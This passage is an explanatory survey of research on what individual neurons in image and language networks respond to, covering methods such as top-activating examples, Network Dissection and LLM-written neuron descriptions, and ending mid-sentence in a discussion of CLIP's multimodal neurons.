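# Feature learning in neural networks and the meaning of individual neurons

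## What is a neuron, and what would it be for one to have a meaning?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A neuron, or unit, is one component of a hidden layer, and for each input it outputs a single number, called its activation. What a neuron responds to is learned in training rather than programmed. Training that changes what the hidden neurons respond to is called feature learning, and it often produces neurons that respond to things people can name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that Geoffrey Hinton found interpretable neurons in a small trained network in 1986. By the mid-2010s, researchers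 inspecting neurons by hand had found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation in text.

Whether such a neuron has a meaning depends on how we define "meaning." This section starts with the neuron's arithmetic because it limits what the neuron could mean.

### What a neuron computes

The plainest neuron takes a list of numbers x from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and replaces a negative total by zero:

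a = ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The dot product w·x is large when the input x points in the same direction as the weights w, so the weights determine which inputs activate the neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example without a bias. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its dot product with the same inputs is −3.02, so it outputs zero.

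In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, one small set of weights slides across the picture. The same formula applies at every position (i, j), with x now standing for the patch of the previous layer around that position:

a(i, j) = ReLU(w·x(i, j) + b)

The result is a map of activations, and the set of weights and its map together make up a channel. As Feucht and Bau note, some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the map, but much of the work on interpreting image networks uses it for the whole channel. Taking the largest or average value in the map gives one number per image.

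Current language models need a third formula. They are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as a running sum: each layer adds its output to whatever the earlier layers have put there. Part of each layer, the attention block, moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and contains the neurons. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families these neurons are gated. Each has two lists of input weights, g and u, and one fixed output vector d:

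a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), and the neuron adds a·d to the residual stream

SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smoothed ReLU, close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. (Gemma uses GELU, a very similar curve, instead.) Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers of 14,336 such neurons each, or 458,752 in all (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*).

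A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative. If g·x = 4, SiLU gives about 3.93, so the activation is +11.8 when u·x = 3 and −11.8 when u·x = −3. If g·x = −4, SiLU gives about −0.07, and the activation is within about 0.2 of zero for either value of u·x. So g·x largely determines whether the neuron does anything, and the sign of u·x determines whether it adds d to the residual stream or subtracts it. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes an imaginary neuron for which g detects that a verb should come next, while u and d both lie along the direction for the word "review". When a verb is due and the residual stream already points towards "review", the neuron pushes it further in that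 direction. If the stream points away from "review" instead, the neuron pushes it further away.

The two poles need not concern the same subject. When g·x is large, the activation is close to the plain product (g·x)(u·x), which equals ¼[((g+u)·x)² − ((g−u)·x)²]. Inputs along g+u therefore drive the positive pole, and inputs along g−u drive the negative one. If g and u have similar lengths, those two directions are at right angles, and the neuron in effect responds to two separate things. If g and u were the same vector, g−u would be zero and there would be no negative pole. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that g and u were close to perpendicular in the models they surveyed, and that strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. They count every gated neuron as two features. Naming such a neuron from its highest activations alone leaves out the negative pole.

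### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the output is from the right one. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number. This repeats over the training data, often for millions of steps. For a ReLU neuron, ∂L/∂w is some number times the input x when the neuron is active and zero when it is not, so each example that activates the neuron adds a small multiple of its input to the weights or subtracts one. The data specify only what the output should be. Smolensky writes in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that hidden units are never "told" what their values should be. A network can also fit its data while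 its hidden neurons' weights barely move from their random starting values, mostly by changing how later weights combine those neurons' outputs. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and a neuron in it has no learned meaning.

### Features, concepts and directions

A concept is a property or thing that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "French text". A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent, whether or not anyone can name it. Papers define these terms differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors, and they prefer to leave human understanding out of the definition. Barez and colleagues nearly swap the terms. Their "concept" may be something people have no word for, and their "feature" is a representation that matches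 a concept people can interpret.

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space and represents a weighted mixture of neurons. A single neuron is the arrow with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Asking whether neurons have meanings therefore amounts to asking whether features lie along these single-neuron arrows or at an angle to them.

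The question hardly makes sense in the residual stream, because its axes are arbitrary. One could rotate every vector in it, rotate the weights that act on it to match, and the network would compute exactly the same thing. Inside the MLP, such a rotation would change the result, because the ReLU or SiLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though Bereska and Gavves stress that they need not do so. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a polysemantic channel that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features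 than it has neurons.

### Three claims about neurons

People who say that neurons have meanings may be making any of three claims.

- (a) Some neurons respond selectively to a concept that a person can name.
- (b) The network uses that response as the concept: what it does next depends on the neuron in the way it should depend on the concept.
- (c) Most neurons have an accurate description, so that a person could read the network neuron by neuron.

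Claim (a) is about inputs and activations, and observation can settle it. We need to measure the neuron's selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class or concept than to others. The inputs on which it stays silent matter as much as those on which it fires, since a neuron that fires on all French text and on half of everything else does not specifically detect French.

Settling (b) requires intervening on the neuron, either by setting its activation to zero or to its average (ablation) or by raising or lowering it (steering), and watching the output. Barez and colleagues ask for evidence from both observation and intervention before they will say that a neuron corresponds to "blue": it must be strongly active at the word and near zero elsewhere, and changing it must move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The most serious objection in *Artificial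 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) to attributing concepts to single units is that a neuron associated with a concept need not play that concept's part in the prediction. Later layers may give the neuron almost no weight or use it for something else.

A gated neuron adds a complication because it has an input side and an output side. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) treats g and u as the neuron's "readers" and d as its "writer", and analyses them separately. The two sides can differ in content, as in Gerstner and Schütze's example of a neuron that detects Ireland and adds Dublin. Calling it an Ireland neuron would describe its input correctly but mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of switching it off.

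Claim (c) is much broader, and examples do little to support it. A hundred neurons with very clear meanings would be only about one in 4,600 of those in Llama 3.1 8B. To support (c), descriptions would have to cover most neurons and both poles, hold at moderate activations as well as at the peaks, and together account for what the network does. Someone can accept (a) and (b) for many neurons and still think (c) is hopeless. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field arises because one side defends (a) while the other attacks (c).

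The difference between (a) and (b) matters in practice when a network relies on the wrong cue. Suppose that in a set of training photographs, nearly all the water birds appear over water and nearly all the land birds over land. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the correct answer. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but fails under other conditions, such as when a duck stands on a lawn. Finding a neuron that responds to water establishes (a) but doesn't show that the network relies on the background, since a network that classifies birds by their beaks might represent water too. There is evidence that the network relies on the shortcut only if its answer changes when someone alters that neuron.

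### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing comes from neuroscience. Black and colleagues recount how recordings from single cells revealed detectors for small moving patches in the frog's retina (1959) and for edges in the visual cortex (1962). If cells further along the pathway respond to increasingly complex things, the series might end in a cell for one particular person. Jerome Lettvin, who had worked on the frog, made a joke of this in a lecture at MIT in 1969. In the version retold in *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), a fictional neurosurgeon operates on Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, and removes every brain cell that encodes his mother, then moves on to "grandmother cells". At about the same time, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects. Barwich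 argues that nobody disproved the grandmother cell. The idea faded partly because it was vague. It was never clear whether the cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *any* grandmother, or whether her voice should activate it as well as her face. The same questions arise when researchers label artificial neurons.

The best-known evidence came from patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues showed eight such patients about 90 pictures per session and recorded from 993 "units". Of these, 343 were single cells and the rest were mixed signals from several cells. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one responded consistently to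 different views of the same person, animal, building or object. One cell fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her in costume as Catwoman, a drawing of her, and her written name.

This is strong evidence for (a), in brains. The study could not test (b), because it recorded cells without altering them. The researchers also expressly declined to conclude that any cell coded for only one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, and the researchers reasoned that, having found a picture that drove a cell after trying so few, they should expect the cell to have other triggers. The Aniston cell also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Feucht and Bau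 report that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the 2005 authors, has since come to doubt this line of work. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* sets out a more modest reading called sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each person. The grandmother cell is the extreme case, where the group has one member.

Researchers on artificial networks had meanwhile built a theory around the opposite idea. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) acknowledge that a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit, is the most straightforward scheme and the easiest to understand. In a distributed representation, a thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This increases capacity, since ten on–off units can represent only ten things locally but have 1,024 possible patterns. However,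 the patterns can interfere with each other when several things are present at once. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) applied distributed representations to networks that learn.

Single units can have meanings in a distributed representation, although the term is often taken to imply that they don't. A pattern for "grandmother" might consist of units for "old", "female" and "relative", each perfectly selective, with no unit for the grandmother herself. Under this theory, the concepts people care about need not each have a neuron, so it bears mainly on (c). Arora and colleagues open their 2026 paper with this point, which they credit to Smolensky, and then argue that researchers have given up on neurons too readily. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still describes it as a fundamental question in both neuroscience and AI whether individual neurons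 correspond to single concepts.

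## How do researchers find out what a neuron responds to?

To show that a neuron responds selectively to a concept, researchers have to think of the concept and then check it against the neuron's activations. The oldest methods help only with the first step, so people have to do the check by eye. Network Dissection automated the check for image networks in 2017, and since 2023 researchers have used language models to write and test descriptions of neurons.

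### Top-activating examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look at the top few. Researchers usually highlight the part of each picture where the activation map peaks or, for a language model, the tokens that activate the neuron. If the top 15 pictures all show table lamps, they call the neuron a lamp detector. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used labels of this kind as a human baseline in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Three people looked at each unit's top image patches and wrote a short phrase, and others then voted on whether the phrase fitted.

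This procedure assumes that a neuron stands for one property, but as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, this isn't guaranteed. The results also depend on the collection. If every lamp in it stands on a bedside table, the top examples can't show whether the neuron responds to lamps or to bedside tables.

Judging a neuron by its strongest activations also means assuming that they are representative of the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each test image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top 50% for 77%. A top image therefore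 matters several times as much as an average one, but top images are too few to account for much of the neuron's effect.

A neuron can also respond more weakly to something unrelated to what activates it most. Neuron 136 in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow neuron and miss the weaker response.

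### Feature visualization

Researchers can also synthesise an input instead of searching for one. Feucht and Bau trace this method, feature visualization, to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan. Writing a(x) for the neuron's activation on an image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of the image's pixel values, ‖x‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and ρ is a fixed number. The search starts from a random image and uses gradient ascent on the pixels while the weights stay fixed. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then rescales the image to length ρ.

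Without the length constraint, there may be no maximum. For a neuron in the first layer with a = ReLU(w·x), doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so the search could go on forever. With the length fixed, the best input is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the neuron's weights. Deeper neurons have no such formula, and searches from different starting points may end at different images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan's method produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late ones.

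Fixing the length doesn't make the image look like anything. Many different inputs can activate a deep neuron strongly, and plenty of them look like noise to a person. Later methods therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images unlike natural ones, such as those in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight. Zhou and colleagues recount that some researchers went further and searched only among pictures that a separate image-generating network could produce. These pictures can look very realistic, but much of the realism comes from that network. A regulariser strong enough to make the pictures readable also makes them reveal less about the neuron.

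Feature visualization can separate things that always occur together in photographs. If only the lamp activates the neuron, the optimised image need not contain a bedside table. The method's main weakness is that it shows only one peak in the neuron's response, so it has the same problem as in the case of neuron 136, but in a more extreme form. It is also harder to apply to language models, because a token can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can.

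### Network Dissection

Both methods described so far produce pictures that a person must interpret, which is slow for a network with thousands of units and gives no common scale for comparing the units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used labelled images instead of human interpretation. They merged several existing datasets into Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. People had marked most of the concepts pixel by pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

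The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept, and measures how well it does this:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above T. Call this active region M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the region L where the concept appears, using the intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums run over the images that have labels of the concept's type.
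5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 4%.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, a concept covers 10,000, and the two regions share 1,000. Their union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 1,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/14,000, or 7.1%, which is well above the threshold for a detector. Yet only 20% of the unit's active pixels lie on the concept, and they cover only 10% of the concept's area. The label "detector" therefore overstates how well some units match their concepts.

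However, the threshold in step 2 limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 10% even when every active pixel is correct. A unit with a low score may still detect its concept fairly well. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a unit that matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%. On a separate set of photographs, a cut-off on the unit's peak activation alone separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

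### What Network Dissection found

The 2017 experiments covered the main image networks of the time. Some learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and others to name the scenes in Places, a collection of kitchens, coasts, runways and so on. The slides for a talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, give the number of object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and of the much deeper ResNet:

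| Network | Trained on | Units that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

Just under a third of the 256 units in AlexNet's layer detected objects when the network had trained on Places, compared with 38% of the 2,048 units in ResNet's. ResNet's extra detectors were mostly duplicates, with about nine units per object compared with AlexNet's two. When Zhou and colleagues counted distinct concepts of every type, ResNet ranked first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more distinct detectors than training on ImageNet, even though the Places networks were given no object labels, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it.

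Early layers mostly contain detectors for colours and textures, and later layers contain more object detectors. The table below shows this for an AlexNet trained on Places, using labels that people wrote. It also shows how often other people accepted these labels, and how often they accepted Network Dissection's labels for the same units.

| Layer | Units people could label | Colour units | Object units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
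|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are clearly worse, especially in the first layer, partly because Network Dissection can only assign labels from Broden. If a unit responds to something that isn't in Broden, it scores badly or gets the nearest available label. Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people described as responding to horizontal lines. It also gives each unit a single label, even when the unit passes the cut-off for several concepts. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

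In 2020 Bau and colleagues relied less on hand-labelled images by using a second network to outline 1,825 concepts. They also relaxed the threshold to the top 1% of activations. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units, they found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they found detectors for only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. They then dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Its concept units were most varied in the middle layers, and more of them matched parts (41) than whole objects (19).

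The training task affects which detectors appear. Bau and colleagues examined ten networks trained on unlabelled data, with tasks such as solving puzzles made from images or predicting the sounds that go with a video. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. Retraining a network on a new task also changed some of its units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still detected the same concepts, while a detector for white dogs became one for waterfalls.

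In the 2017 comparisons, an AlexNet with random weights had fewer distinct detectors than any trained network. Learning must therefore account for much of the match between units and concepts, though not necessarily all of it. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units in random networks that are selective for faces, and for 39 of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet. The two results are compatible because responding more strongly to one class than to others is less demanding than outlining it. Still, a selective neuron is evidence of feature learning only if an untrained network would be unlikely to contain a similar one.

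### Rotating the axes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. This suggested that readable concepts might lie in almost every direction of a layer's activation space, in which case finding one on a neuron's axis would be no surprise. Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection.

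Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied their activations f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q. Each of the 256 rotated units in Qf(x) is a mixture of all the original ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it, and the rest of the network, g, then gives exactly the original output g(f(x)). The rotated units matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals. If Szegedy's claim were right, they should have matched about as many, though perhaps different ones. Smaller rotations reduced the number of matches by less, and when the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, the number of matches fell in both.

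Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from the rotated version. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy on the Places scenes was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without, so the upper layers could use the features almost equally well in either form. How well neurons match concepts is therefore separate from how well the network performs. Similarly, batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but sharply reduced the number of concept detectors.

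This is good evidence that the neurons' own axes are special in these layers. But the experiment compared neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen mixture of neurons would match a concept better than any single neuron does.

The rotated units also show that top-activating examples can mislead. The top images for some of these units all showed heads, for instance, but the units scored lower than the real head units over the whole dataset. A person looking only at the top images could easily have missed the difference.

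### Descriptions written by language models

There is no Broden for text. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model might represent, let alone a dataset with all of them marked. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided the need for a list by having one language model describe the neurons of another. They applied GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to GPT-2, a much smaller one from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

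1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives a few excerpts of text that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation on each token scaled to run from 0 to 10. It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives the description and some new excerpts, without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

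Suppose the description is "deadlines" and the new excerpt is "Submissions are due September". If the simulator predicts 2, 0, 10 and 6 for the four words and the real activations are 0, 0, 10 and 8, the correlation is 0.96. Halving all the predictions would leave the correlation unchanged, because it doesn't depend on scale.

To score well, a description must be specific enough to predict the neuron's activations on text the explainer has not used. What the score establishes depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test. If most of them activate the neuron strongly, the test covers the same narrow range as looking at top examples. Random excerpts make the test harder, since a vague description will predict activity where there is none.

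Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its description after checking them, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. But according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, which was discouraging for applying the method to the largest models. Even the best-scoring descriptions can mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates among those in which GPT-4 had the most confidence.

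Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the method much cheaper in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described every neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. They made three main changes. They collected top examples separately for each neuron's positive and negative activations. They generated 25 candidate descriptions from different sets of examples and kept the one that scored best. They also trained a small model to do the simulation, because using a large one for every candidate would have cost too much.

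Generating many candidate descriptions matters because most are bad. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring description was of word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", while the others were of things like technical terms and official documents. Describing both poles also helped. One neuron's positive pole responds to words such as "east" and "Eastern" and its negative pole to places in the Pacific Northwest, so together they look like a single east–west scale.

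Choi and colleagues' descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the same neurons. This doesn't show that the automated method explains neurons better than people do, because it chooses its descriptions by how well a simulator can use them, and the human annotators had no such help. Most of the test excerpts were also ones that activated the neuron strongly, typically 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues observed that some of the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

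### More than one description per neuron

All these methods summarise a neuron in one phrase, which can't work well if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, writes a long account of everything the top excerpts might have in common, then splits it into separate conditions ("activates when…"). A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and each group becomes one description. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each description up to five times, using the simulation score as feedback.

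Across three open models, this gave an average of 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The comparison was only with a version of NeuronScope that skips the rewriting, so it doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one. The neurons were also the 200 most frequently active in each layer, which are probably not typical.

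A neuron can have several descriptions without having several meanings. For one Llama neuron, the earlier method's description was the names of some US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and the name of any town anywhere. These describe one subject at three levels of generality. The number of descriptions is therefore a poor measure of polysemanticity unless someone checks that the descriptions are unrelated.

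Oikarinen and Weng take a different approach and describe a neuron in an image network as a weighted sum of concepts:

a(x) ≈ w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x, as estimated by a separate network trained on images and captions. The method searches a vocabulary of several thousand words for at most ten concepts whose probabilities, in a weighted sum, best predict the neuron's activation. It fits the sum to the neuron's whole range of activations, so the explanation can include concepts that activate the neuron weakly as well as those that activate it strongly. The explanation for neuron 136 includes dogs as well as snow.

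They then tested several methods on all the images held back from the fitting, not just those that strongly activated the neuron. For the neurons just before ResNet-50's output, Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the real activations. Two other single-label methods scored 0.09 and 0.19, and the weighted sums scored 0.38. Ten adjustable weights should fit better than one fixed label, but the gap is large, and it persisted when they used a different kind of network as the simulator.

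Oikarinen and Weng also tried a stricter test, which Bills and colleagues had introduced. It replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's output changes. A perfect description would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation instead would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07, and none of the earlier methods scored more than about 0.02. Bills and colleagues had also found that most of their descriptions scored close to zero on this test when the excerpts were random. The low scores could be due to the descriptions, the simulator, or the neurons themselves. Oikarinen and Weng expect better tools to help, but suspect that much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no short description.

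## Which neurons with clear meanings have been found?

Many neurons may have no short description, but researchers have found some that have one. The evidence for the famous ones ranges from a single accuracy figure to months of experiments on ten neurons.

### Objects that the training labels did not name

A neuron that responds to cats is unsurprising in a network trained on photographs labelled "cat". Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether such neurons would form without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct the frames, with a penalty for activating many units at once. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 other images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation cut-offs and kept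 the most accurate.

The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Choosing the neuron and the cut-off using the test images inflates this figure, but probably not by much, since the best neuron in the untrained network scored only 67.0%. The best of 100,000 simple filters made from training images scored 74.0%. Le and colleagues retrained the network after removing every frame in which a face-detection program found a face. The best neuron then scored 72.5%, so the original neuron's accuracy depended on the faces in the training data.

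The best neuron for human bodies classified about 77% of images correctly, and the best neuron for cats, which became the study's most famous result, was correct on about 75%.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained an AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by scene, with 205 categories such as bedrooms and streets. Crowdworkers then looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, named their common theme, and marked the ones that didn't fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three-quarters of the regions fitted the theme. In the last convolutional layer, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. Another 115 detected no object.

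These detectors were mostly for objects that help tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). The researchers also removed as much of each picture as they could without changing the network's answer. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures and the bookcase in 96% of bookshop pictures. The network's answers therefore depend on objects, but the experiment altered pictures rather than neurons, so it can't show that the answers depend on the detectors.

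### Curve detectors

Probably no neurons have had closer study than ten that respond to curves in InceptionV1, the image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them to persuade sceptics. Most researchers already accepted that first layers contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex and easy to draw. Each of the ten neurons prefers curves at a particular orientation. The evidence, much of it about a neuron called 3b:379, came from several directions:

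- Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the search rewarded variety.
- One researcher sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation.
- Many of the images that activated the neuron most were of clocks. To check that it wasn't a clock detector, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which shows what contributed to the response. The contributions came from the curves.
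- When the team rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as another's rose.
- Drawings of curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated the neuron more strongly as the team rounded them off.

A year later, in *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team worked out from the weights how the network detects curves and rebuilt the mechanism in an artificial network of their own. Coincidence might explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Cammarata and colleagues say their evidence establishes causality, meaning that the neuron fires because of curves themselves and not something that tends to accompany them. This is a strong form of claim (a), that the neuron responds selectively to a concept, but it does not settle claim (b), that the network uses the response as the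 concept.

Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. Most images labelled as curves seemed to activate neuron 3b:379 weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors, so they gave no figure for the proportion of curves the neuron detects. When they weighted images by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

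The obvious detectors also do not account for everything in these early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary, and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

### People and ideas in CLIP

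CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. These neurons are in the last convolutional layer of the half of CLIP that processes images. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". Another, for the TV show *Friends*, responds to Jennifer Aniston, who doesn't have a separate neuron.

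Goh and colleagues studied the Donald Trump neuron most closely, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly, and rainbow flags and pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activation below zero. They therefore compare these neurons to topics, with the person as the strongest of many associations. Their plots show how often a strong activation comes from an image related to Trump, but they don't measure how often pictures of him activate the neuron strongly.

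The label that fits a neuron can also depend on how strongly it fires. A neuron for East Africa fires most strongly at flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, are mostly responses to people's ethnicity.

Because these neurons respond to both objects and words, a written label can change CLIP's answer. With "iPod" written across it, a picture of a meerkat became an iPod with 95.5% confidence. To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues added eight copies of a word to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7–8% of the pixels:

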